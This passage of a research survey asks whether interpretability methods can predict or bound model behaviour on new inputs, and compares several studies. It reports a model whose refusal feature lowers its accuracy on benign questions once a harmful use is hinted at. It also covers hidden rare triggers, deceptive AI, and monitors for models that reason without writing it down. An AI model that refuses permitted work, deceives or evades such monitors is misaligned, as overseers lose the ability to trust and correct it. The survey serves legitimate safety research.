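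Even if every readable graph were correct, covering only a quarter of prompts would seriously limit a guarantee, because most of a bank's wrongful refusals could be among the decisions it cannot trace. The traceable prompts are also not a random sample, since a model that reaches a decision in a strange way may well produce a graph that nobody can understand.

### Scoring a description of a feature

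Researchers usually test a feature's description, such as "mentions of missed payments", by how well it predicts the feature's activity. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), researchers at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activity marked on each token and asked it for a description. They then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity on other passages from the description alone, and scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activity. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the multilayer perceptrons of GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8.

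Scores like this depend on which passages are in the test. Suppose a feature is active on every loan application that mentions a missed payment and on 2% of the others. If half the applications in the test set mention one, 98% of the applications that activate the feature fit its description. If only 1% of real applications do, the share falls to about a third, even though the feature and its description haven't changed. A loan officer who relied on the feature to find missed payments would then be wrong about most of the applications that activate it.

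*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the same descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. A neuron had to be active on all the texts that fit its description and on no others. A separate test measured whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model used the described concept. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no effect on the model's use of the concepts.

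The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the features. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in automated scores. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and treating 0.8 as a fixed standard of reliability would be risky.

### Descriptions that change with the data

A description of a neuron can fit one dataset but be misleading for another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, by collecting the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. These sentences often shared an obvious theme within one dataset, but a different theme when they were drawn from another. This happens partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so a complicated pattern of activity can look like a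 simple concept.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) uses a translation example to show why more data of the same kind would not help decide between two descriptions of a neuron. Spanish requires a translator to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose a neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, and in all the available text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The descriptions "doctor" and "man" then fit the neuron's activity equally well. If the neuron responds to "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it responds to "man", the model is correctly translating the stated gender. Only a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job can show which description is right.

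Lee and colleagues also describe a 2024 case in which researchers studying sparse autoencoders identified a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted data. The feature did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text, so anyone monitoring it to detect refusals would need to know which kind of text the model was reading. Increasing a feature's activity to control a model may likewise change the output as intended on one input but do nothing or have side effects on another.

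Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data can also learn different features if they start from different random points, as Biderman and colleagues point out. A developer who repeats the analysis may therefore get a different list of concepts for the same network.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder features are useful in practice by using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Detectors built from a few features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds of request than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The network contained the information needed for detection, since the probe could use it, but the small sets of features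 did not capture it in a form that generalized to the new requests. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority afterward.

### Interpretability as a source of tests

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a form of evaluation if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small changes to the input do not overturn it. It is predictive if it has definite implications for untested conditions. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards.

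| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their answers on concepts chosen by experts, such as visible signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. The ratings are a position paper's judgments, not measurements, but the experiments on features support the low marks for reproducibility.

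The most practical part of the proposal is to use explanations to choose test inputs. If a translation model's features for gender and profession turn out to overlap, researchers can predict that it will mistranslate sentences about female doctors, even if nobody has noticed such errors, and then test it on such sentences. Wang and colleagues similarly used their circuit to predict that a second "Mary" would cause GPT-2 Small to make errors.

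An incomplete explanation can still be useful in this way if it points the developer to an input on which the model might fail. Running the model shows whether it does. If the model passes, the developer has ruled out that suspected failure on the inputs tried. The explanation would not lead the developer to test for failures that depend on connections missing from the circuit, like the ten from the second "Mary".

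## Forecasting behavior under distribution shift from model internals

Researchers can test a circuit on new prompts only if they have those prompts. A bank that plans to lend in another country, for example, doesn't have the new applications yet. It would like to use its model's internal activity on current applications to predict how the model will treat applicants unlike any the model has seen. Lee and colleagues describe detecting failures of generalization as a significant challenge for current interpretability, but researchers have had some success in small, controlled settings.

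### Two rules that agree on every training string

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from left to right.

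| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `(()(` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Only in the shifted test |

The string `())(` has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. Every training string satisfies both the equal-count rule and the matching rule, or neither, so a model's answers on ordinary strings can't show which rule it follows.

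All 270 models labeled at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but they differed widely on 1,000 strings like `())(`. On those strings, 66 models always followed the counting rule and three always followed the nesting rule. Most followed each rule some of the time. The models varied in number of layers (one to three), number of attention heads, starting weights, order of training examples and weight decay (a training penalty that keeps weights small).

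### What attention patterns predicted

The models give their answer at the end of the string, so Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives to each parenthesis from that point. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by then. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. Ordinary false strings such as `()))` also contain violations, so the researchers could study how heads respond to violations without using shifted strings.

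They call a head hierarchical if some attention cutoff perfectly separates violations from other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. They predicted that a model with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule on shifted strings.

No one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labeled most shifted strings according to the nesting rule. The method missed about a third of the models that did so.

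Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out models. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
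| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The attention statistics describe properties such as how concentrated a head's attention is, not violations. When results from similar models were already available for each training setting, the settings alone were better predictors than any internal signal. Internal signals were more useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new.

This is good evidence that a network's activity on ordinary inputs can carry information about its behavior on shifted ones, but the bank would have trouble using either method. Predicting from attention statistics required training on at least 150 models whose shifted behavior was already known, and the bank has one model. Looking for hierarchical heads avoids that training but requires knowing both candidate rules. Anyone who knows both rules can find out which one the model mostly follows by running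 it on a few dozen strings like `())(`, where the rules disagree.

A forecast can also count as correct despite many errors. To calculate the 96% figure, Li and colleagues counted a model as following the nesting rule if it did so on more than half of the shifted strings. Only 28 of the 270 models followed the rule on at least 90% of the strings.

Li and colleagues found a weaker effect in 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. The training data included statements like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

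Some models had a head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary, and 76% of these models mostly followed the main-clause rule on the shifted sentences. But the reported figures imply that about two-thirds of all the models did, so models with the head were only about nine percentage points more likely to do so than models overall.

### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, ablating them should make a model follow it less closely. Li and colleagues tested this in the parenthesis models by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The result depended on the type of hierarchical head.

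Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last parenthesis is itself a violation, and to the other positions if it is not. On shifted strings, ablating violation-detecting heads made models follow the nesting rule less closely, as expected, but ablating sign-matching heads made models follow it more closely. The sign-matching heads had been suppressing rule-following, although their presence predicted it about as well as the presence of violation-detecting heads did.

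This contrast appears only when the heads are sorted by their behavior on shifted strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings favored violations on shifted ones. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behavior on ordinary strings, the only information a forecaster would have, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting behavior. The heads used for the forecast were therefore more closely tied to the rule than the main result suggests.

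More seriously for developers, the effect of ablation on ordinary strings gave little indication of its effect on shifted ones. Ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so a developer would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Across models, the effects on ordinary and shifted strings correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on ordinary strings but become unreliable when the inputs change.

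In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed behavior by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppressing heads as proof that a predictive signal can suppress the behavior it predicts, but they do not claim that this is common.

### A shortcut that appears only on shifted inputs

Eighteen of the one-layer models followed neither rule on shifted strings. They answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise, so they labeled `())(` true and `))((` false. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong and would have given them about 75% accuracy instead of 99%.

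All 18 were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned the counting rule. Many one-layer models that learned the counting rule also seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase during training. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the 18 models learned to override it on ordinary strings but not on shifted ones. They confirmed the phase only at a few saved points in training, and they haven't isolated the circuit.

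These models are difficult for any method that starts from explained outputs, because an accurate explanation of an ordinary answer would describe the process that produced it, and the shortcut had no detectable effect on ordinary answers. The absence of hierarchical heads correctly indicated that the models would not follow the nesting rule. However, a developer considering only the nesting and counting rules would then have predicted the counting rule and been wrong about more than half of the shifted strings.

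The bank's model might similarly have learned early in training to refuse anyone with an unfamiliar form of address, and later learned to override this for every form used in its home country. Neither explanations of domestic decisions nor 3,000 random tests on domestic applications would reveal the problem.

### Checking whether an answer came from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied whether a language model's internal activity can reveal that a particular answer is wrong. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on five tasks: finding the name that is not repeated in a sentence, checking whether a price is within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and pretending not to know the Harry Potter books. They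 changed each task's prompts in two ways that should not affect how the task is done, such as adding typos or translating the names.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, requires a mechanism that researchers have already identified. In the names task, the model computes a position signal, which records whether the unrepeated name came first or second. The method has four steps:

1. Collect ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
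2. Find the part of the network's activity that carries the position signal, by checking that copying it from one of these prompts to another changes the answer as the mechanism implies.
3. Run the model on a new prompt and copy the same part of its activity into runs on several of the ordinary prompts.
4. Measure how often the answers to the ordinary prompts change as expected.

Suppose an ordinary prompt mentions Mary and then John, repeats "John", and the model correctly answers "Mary". On a new prompt with Chinese names, the model answers with the second name. If it used the position signal to choose that name, copying the signal into its run on the ordinary prompt should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". If the answer doesn't change, the model probably chose the Chinese name some other way, and the method rates that choice as likely to be wrong.

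Huang and colleagues compared simulation with two common alternatives: the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own output, and a probe trained to distinguish right from wrong answers using the network's activity at the end of the prompt. The scores below give the chance that each method ranks a right answer above a wrong one. For each change, they use the better version of simulation and of confidence.

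| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy before and after | Simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Exam questions with a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

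Simulation scored best on eight of the ten changes. Testing only on ordinary prompts can be misleading. On the price task, the probe scored 0.955 and simulation scored 0.907 before the currency changed, so a developer would have chosen the probe, but it did little better than guessing after the change.

Simulation also held up as the shift became more severe. In one version of the country task, the prompt gave two example cities from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence scored at most 0.74, while simulation still scored 0.93.

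The method depends on how much researchers know about the task. For the exam questions, they knew only how the model selects an option by its position, not how it reasons about law or algebra, and simulation had a smaller advantage over confidence. Huang and colleagues also chose changes that don't alter the correct procedure. If a recession changed which applicants were good risks, the bank's model could follow its usual mechanism and still make bad decisions.

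Counterfactual simulation, like attribution, requires running the model on the new prompt first. The bank could use it to send doubtful decisions to a loan officer, which might prevent many errors, but not to forecast decisions. Li and colleagues' forecast needs no shifted inputs, but it gives only one prediction for the whole model and doesn't identify which strings the model will get wrong.

To turn these warnings into a bound on undetected errors, the bank would again need new applications with known correct decisions, and it could use those to measure the model's error rate directly.

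### Whether a signal must be causal to predict

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal its behavior. Li and colleagues argue that an internal pattern can be worth knowing about even if the model doesn't use it that way. They draw a comparison with genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance without first working out the mechanism.

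Joshi and colleagues give the main reason to prefer causal evidence. A signal that only correlates with a behavior may be tracking something else, like the neuron whose activity fitted both "doctor" and "man". If so, it will fail to predict the behavior on inputs where the two no longer occur together. They argue that researchers should state what must stay the same for a finding to hold on new inputs.

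Much of the disagreement seems to arise because Li and colleagues compare different models, while Huang and colleagues compare answers from one model. Across models, sign-matching heads can predict the nesting rule, even without causing it, if the training that produces the rule also tends to produce the heads. Within one model, the task is to tell whether a reliable process produced a particular answer, and activity outside that process can look normal even when the answer is wrong.

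Huang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion. On the Chinese names, a probe trained on the network activity carrying the position signal scored 0.806, while the same kind of probe trained on unrelated activity scored 0.541. But when they reworded the names task instead, the probe trained on unrelated activity scored higher, at 0.749 against 0.665. Some activity in the early layers had a strong causal effect on the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes it easily whether or not its final answer is right.

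Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* for signals that predict without explaining. They compare these signals to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease before they understood the biology. Images of one class, such as dogs, form a cloud of points in an image network's internal activity. They measured how many dimensions each cloud occupies and how efficiently the network compresses it. They expected networks with overly compressed clouds to have features too specialized for new tasks.

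The test used published image networks that come in an older and a newer version, where the newer version is always more accurate on the original task. The goal was to predict which version's features would work better for classifying new kinds of images, such as flowers or aircraft. The geometric measures identified the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the version with the higher original accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

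The advantage is smaller than it looks, because always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, although nobody could have known this beforehand. When Chou and colleagues instead tested networks on blurred or noisy versions of familiar images, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. A developer therefore has to know what kind of shift to expect before choosing a signal, causal or not.

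### Predicting a failure from a mechanism

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal mechanism to find an input that would make the model fail. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, compares it with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit. Some of the attention heads involved attend to the previous line break, where the count starts.

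Gurnee and colleagues then examined what these heads do in a wider range of text. In records of code changes, the heads sometimes attend to the characters "@@", which separate sections, instead of to the previous line break. If the heads start counting from "@@", inserting it into ordinary prose should disrupt the count.

In the test passage, the next word, "aluminum", was too long for the line, and the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Inserting "@@" without changing the length of the line disrupted this prediction, and the heads divided their attention as expected. The researchers also tried 180 different two-character sequences in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely output. The few that caused serious disruption were mostly symbols used in code, and many of them also diverted the counting heads' attention.

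This test is more demanding than showing that a mechanism fits existing data, because the researchers predicted a strange and specific failure that most other insertions did not cause. But studying the heads on ordinary prose alone would not have revealed the weakness. The researchers found it by observing the same heads on a different kind of text, and found the other disruptive symbols by trying many sequences. Like red-teaming, this approach does not estimate how often the model fails.

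### Small tests as a rival to internal signals

Before these studies, *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2023) used attributions to try to predict which of two models would do better on a new kind of text, given ten examples of that text with correct answers. Two models often get similar or equal scores on so few examples, so counting correct answers is often not enough to choose between them.

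One task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The new examples included pairs like "What factors cause a good person to become bad?" and the same question with "good" and "bad" swapped. A model that relies mainly on shared words will wrongly classify these as equivalent. Singhal and colleagues reasoned that the attributions on the swapped words might reveal which models rely on shared words.

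| New examples | Correct rankings from accuracy on ten examples | Correct rankings from the best attribution measure |
|---|---|---|
| Question pairs with swapped words | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| Inference, with one sentence contained in the other | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Inference, with one clause taken from a longer sentence | 81.6% | 87.1% |

The best attribution measures beat the ten-example test each time, but by no more than six points, and they targeted a shortcut that the researchers already knew about. Most measures designed without that knowledge did much worse than the ten-example test. When the models had different architectures, a measure often ranked the same model higher regardless of which ten examples it used, even when that model was worse.

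Standard faithfulness scores don't settle which measure to use. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found that these scores often rise on new kinds of text, but so do the scores for randomly selected words. They recommend trusting an attribution method on new text only if it beats this random baseline.

A current competition tests forecasting on much harder tasks. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose giving participants an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that has solved it and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. Participants must predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions. This is close to what the bank wants, because the prediction starts from one known output and concerns related inputs.

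The organizers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe of the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both scores cover only clear cases, because the competition leaves out those where the changes neither clearly make the model fail nor clearly leave it unaffected. Štefánik and colleagues present the scores as baselines for participants to beat.

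## The arguments for and against extending explanations to a bound

People who expect explanations to support a bound one day usually base this on the hope that understanding how a model works would reveal the limits of what it can do, not on any single forecasting experiment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers can now find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) only by trying prompts until one works. Amodei argues that if they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He adds that businesses avoid using AI in high-stakes financial settings partly because nobody can fully set limits on its behavior.

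For the bank, this hope becomes an argument with four premises:

1. The model produces all its outputs with a limited stock of mechanisms.
2. Explanations of individual outputs identify those mechanisms correctly.
3. The same mechanisms act in the same way on new inputs.
4. Nothing else intervenes to change the output.

If all four are true and the bank has explained enough decisions to find every mechanism, it can work out what the model will do with any application. This knowledge would still hold in a recession, unlike the limit from 3,000 random tests. But a small exception to any premise is enough to invalidate the bound. If each premise failed for 1% of applications, the argument could fail for up to 4% of them, far above the 0.1% limit from testing.

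### How many mechanisms a model has

Researchers keep finding the same kinds of mechanism. Trott notes that models of many sizes have induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes families of similar features, such as neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. Olah compares a network organized this way to a large database, which people can understand without reading every entry.

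However, a language model also stores many facts that matter for very few inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small networks by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, notes that language models store facts about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the study's authors. Their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens of text. If a mechanism matters for one loan application in a million, the bank has only a 0.3% chance of coming across it in 3,000 explained decisions.

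The bank could instead estimate how much it is missing, using a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose the bank explains 3,000 randomly chosen decisions, and 30 of them involve a mechanism that appears only once in the sample. About 30/3,000, or 1%, of future decisions will involve a mechanism the bank hasn't seen. This is a legitimate way to get from individual explanations to an average-case claim, provided the mix of applicants stays the same and the bank can tell which mechanism produced each decision.

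### Whether explanations identify the mechanism

Attributions alone can't identify the mechanism, because models that behave differently can receive the same scores. Interventions on a network's internal activity provide much better evidence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Adding a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer reduced accuracy to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

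The researchers traced the drop in accuracy to attention. An attention head compares a query from one position in the text with a key from each earlier position, and attends most where the two match. Features that detect harm affected the keys, and a feature associated with refusal affected the query. Together they weakened the match, so the heads attended less to the correct answer. Turning down the single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

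This is strong evidence that the feature causes most of the errors on these questions. It is much weaker evidence about other questions, because the researchers tested the intervention on the same 129 questions, and the model still got nine of them wrong. Researchers may also succeed mainly at explaining easier cases, since attribution graphs gave insight into only about a quarter of prompts.

Several different circuits may also explain the same behavior equally well, as Makou and colleagues found, but this affects prediction only if the circuits give different outputs on new inputs.

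### Whether mechanisms act the same way on new inputs

Mechanisms often carry over, as with the attention heads that GPT-2 Small used to choose between names. But inserting "@@" disrupted the heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, and 18 of the small models trained on parentheses followed a first-symbol shortcut that had no detectable effect on ordinary strings.

*Toy Models of Superposition* suggests why an explanation can look better on familiar inputs than it is. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features' directions overlap and activity from one feature slightly interferes with others. In the toy networks, features that occurred together often had perpendicular directions, which prevented this interference. Researchers who study only a narrow set of inputs may therefore see little of it. An unusual input could combine features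 that rarely occurred together in training and whose directions overlap. The paper concludes that such narrow evidence is unlikely to support claims about a model's safety, which require an account that holds for all inputs, including those outside the training distribution.

A defender of the argument could stop assuming that the mechanism always operates and check it case by case, as in the counterfactual simulation of Huang and colleagues. This may well be the most practical way to repair the premise, but it flags doubtful decisions only after the model has made them.

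### Whether anything else intervenes

Superposition creates a further problem for the premise that nothing else affects the output. Suppose a toy network has 100 features and should reproduce the strength of each one. Without superposition, its output for the first feature depends on the input features with weights

(1, 0, 0, 0, …)

With superposition, the weights look more like

(1, ε, −ε, ε, …)

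If ε is 0.1, an attacker who changes each of the other 99 features by 0.1 in the most damaging direction can shift the output by 0.99, almost as much as switching the first feature fully on. An explanation of an ordinary output could reasonably leave out these features' contributions because they are tiny and partly cancel, but an attacker can make them all shift the output in the same direction.

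In the 2022 toy networks, vulnerability to small deliberate changes to the input more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extends this work with networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. By varying how often features are present, it provides evidence that superposition and robustness affect each other.

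Training networks to resist small changes might therefore help. The 2022 study tried this and reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against changes 80% as large as the input. Nobody can yet measure superposition exactly in a real model, since that would require knowing all the features the model has learned. The study also acknowledges good explanations of real models' vulnerability that don't involve superposition.

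The small contributions may have little effect on ordinary inputs, so an average-case bound could still hold. A worst-case bound is much harder to establish because, as with compact proofs, it has to allow for all the leftover errors adding up.

### Behavior that leaves no trace in ordinary outputs

Suppose the bank's model approves any application that contains one very rare combination of entries. On every other application, the part of the network that recognizes this combination is inactive, so ablating it would not change the decision. A good attribution would give it no weight, and an accurate self-explanation would not mention it. These explanations would be faithful, because the combination plays no part in those decisions, so making them more faithful would not reveal it.

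Explaining more outputs would not help much either, because a random sample of explained decisions is no more likely to include the trigger combination than a plain test sample of the same size. An explanation would be more useful than a plain test if the trigger appeared on the form of someone who deserved approval anyway. The output would look normal, but the explanation might show that the model approved the applicant for the wrong reason.

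### Explaining a rare outcome without predicting it

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it. On this view, an adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known those laws and conditions beforehand. The toy lending rule fits this account. The law is that the model denies every applicant with a score below 650, the conditions are the applicant's four entries, and the denial follows from them.

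Michael Scriven gave a counterexample in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959). Paresis, a severe brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so syphilis seems to explain why a patient has it. Yet most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only that a patient had syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not get paresis.

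Hempel replied that syphilis is only part of an explanation of paresis. Buying a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery, but it doesn't explain why one ticket won and the others lost. A full explanation would include whatever sets apart the minority of syphilis patients who develop paresis, and would then allow a prediction.

Many explanations of AI outputs are incomplete in the same way. A chat model that chooses its words partly at random may give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries at the same request. The wording of the request may help explain that answer, but anyone predicting the next one should still expect it to be harmless.

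Hempel's thesis implies that an adequate explanation could have predicted the output it explains. Even if he was right, the bank still needs predictions about other applicants. Those have to come from the general law in the explanation, and an attribution contains no law. A score of −45 for credit inquiries describes one applicant's form, and the bank can extend it to other forms only because it knows that the toy rule is linear.

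But Scriven's example does support a bound. If only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, the rate of paresis in a population can't exceed the rate of untreated syphilis, however badly doctors predict individual cases. Likewise, if the bank's model could refuse someone wrongly only when a certain mechanism was active, and that mechanism was active on one form in 10,000, the rate of wrongful refusals could be no higher than one in 10,000 forms.

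A bound therefore requires ruling out every other cause of failure, though it doesn't require good predictions of individual failures. Explaining a hundred wrongful refusals would show that the mechanism can cause them, but would leave open whether something else can too.

### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers, proposed a way to rule out other causes. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could check that none of them serves a harmful behavior such as deliberately deceiving the user. Researchers often call this enumerative safety. It would address rare triggers because a complete list would include a feature whether or not any test had activated it.

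Olah's goal is to support claims like "a model will never lie", which must hold even in the worst case and on inputs unlike any in training. Nobody can check every possible input, but it might be possible to check a complete list of features one by one. Olah describes this approach as highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working.

If each neuron represented exactly one feature, researchers could easily make the list by going through the neurons. Superposition prevents this. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers training models without it, for example by penalizing activity in the hidden layer. This works in toy networks but makes them perform worse, and the drop in performance is likely to be large in real language models, which seem to benefit greatly from using superposition to represent rare features.

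Another approach is to train the model normally and search for its features afterward, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders. This doesn't reduce the model's performance, but nobody knows how many features there are to find. For a large model, the search might have to cover the activity of millions of neurons over billions of tokens and list a thousand or more times as many features as there are neurons. The features found also vary with the autoencoder's random starting point, so it is hard to argue that any one list is complete. Researchers could combine the two approaches by training a model with less superposition and then searching it for features. In the study's toy networks, superposition appeared abruptly as conditions changed, so there may be conditions under which a model has none.

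Even a complete list of features would not be enough to bound a model's behavior. Each feature's label would also have to be right for all inputs, including untested ones. A harmful behavior could also come from a combination of harmless features, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. The 2022 study claims only that a complete list would be a significant step toward showing that certain kinds of circuit do not exist.

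Wrongful refusals would probably be especially hard to rule out this way, because the model might make them by giving slightly wrong weights to ordinary features, such as those for inquiries and missed payments. Olah suggests that developers may only need to rule out "deliberate" failures, which seem more likely to have a recognizable feature, but acknowledges that it is unclear how to define them.

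### Why researchers lowered their aims

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) rejects the view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once held this view. It is appealing because a sophisticated deceptive model could produce whatever outputs its testers hoped for, while faking its internal activity seems much harder.

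Nanda agrees that testing outputs has serious flaws but argues that studying internals has flaws just as deep. Superposition and the errors of the best available tools prevent very confident conclusions even when a model is not hiding anything. He also doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. Without a major breakthrough, he expects neither approach to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he leaves open what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

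In the comments on Nanda's post, one person asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. One reply is that if researchers understood 99.9% of it, they could run only that part and would not need to prove anything about the rest. But another participant estimates that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they cover. Another concern is that features could carry unnoticed information in their exact strengths, so a model rebuilt from them might still contain things nobody understood.

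The largest laboratories have since moved toward more modest goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The interpretability team there had focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, but this proved difficult. The team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

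According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools in production. These monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, but they are increasingly needed because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

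OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. The first layer consists of probes of internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and human responders. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming.

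Because these monitors examine each case as it happens, they don't rely on known mechanisms acting the same way on future inputs. But a developer can learn how often a monitor misses something only by testing it, and past incidents may not resemble future ones. The laboratories' change of priorities does not prove that a complete account is impossible, since Lindsey also gives the urgency of present-day safety work as a reason for the change. Still, the researchers with the best access to frontier models no longer make a complete account their main goal.

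### When the explained model changes

Suppose the bank had a complete explanation of its model. It would explain one function f, with particular weights, and retraining replaces f with a different function. New instructions at the start of every prompt change every input but not the weights, so the model may receive inputs unlike any it has received before. A new tool changes the possible inputs and outputs. If the tool lets the model freeze accounts, an explanation of its "approve" and "deny" answers doesn't cover when it will freeze one.

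In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied an unusually drastic kind of retraining. They compared two language models, which predict one token after another, with versions retrained to fill in missing tokens in any order. For each of four tasks, they identified the 1,000 most influential connections in each version, using only examples that both versions got right.

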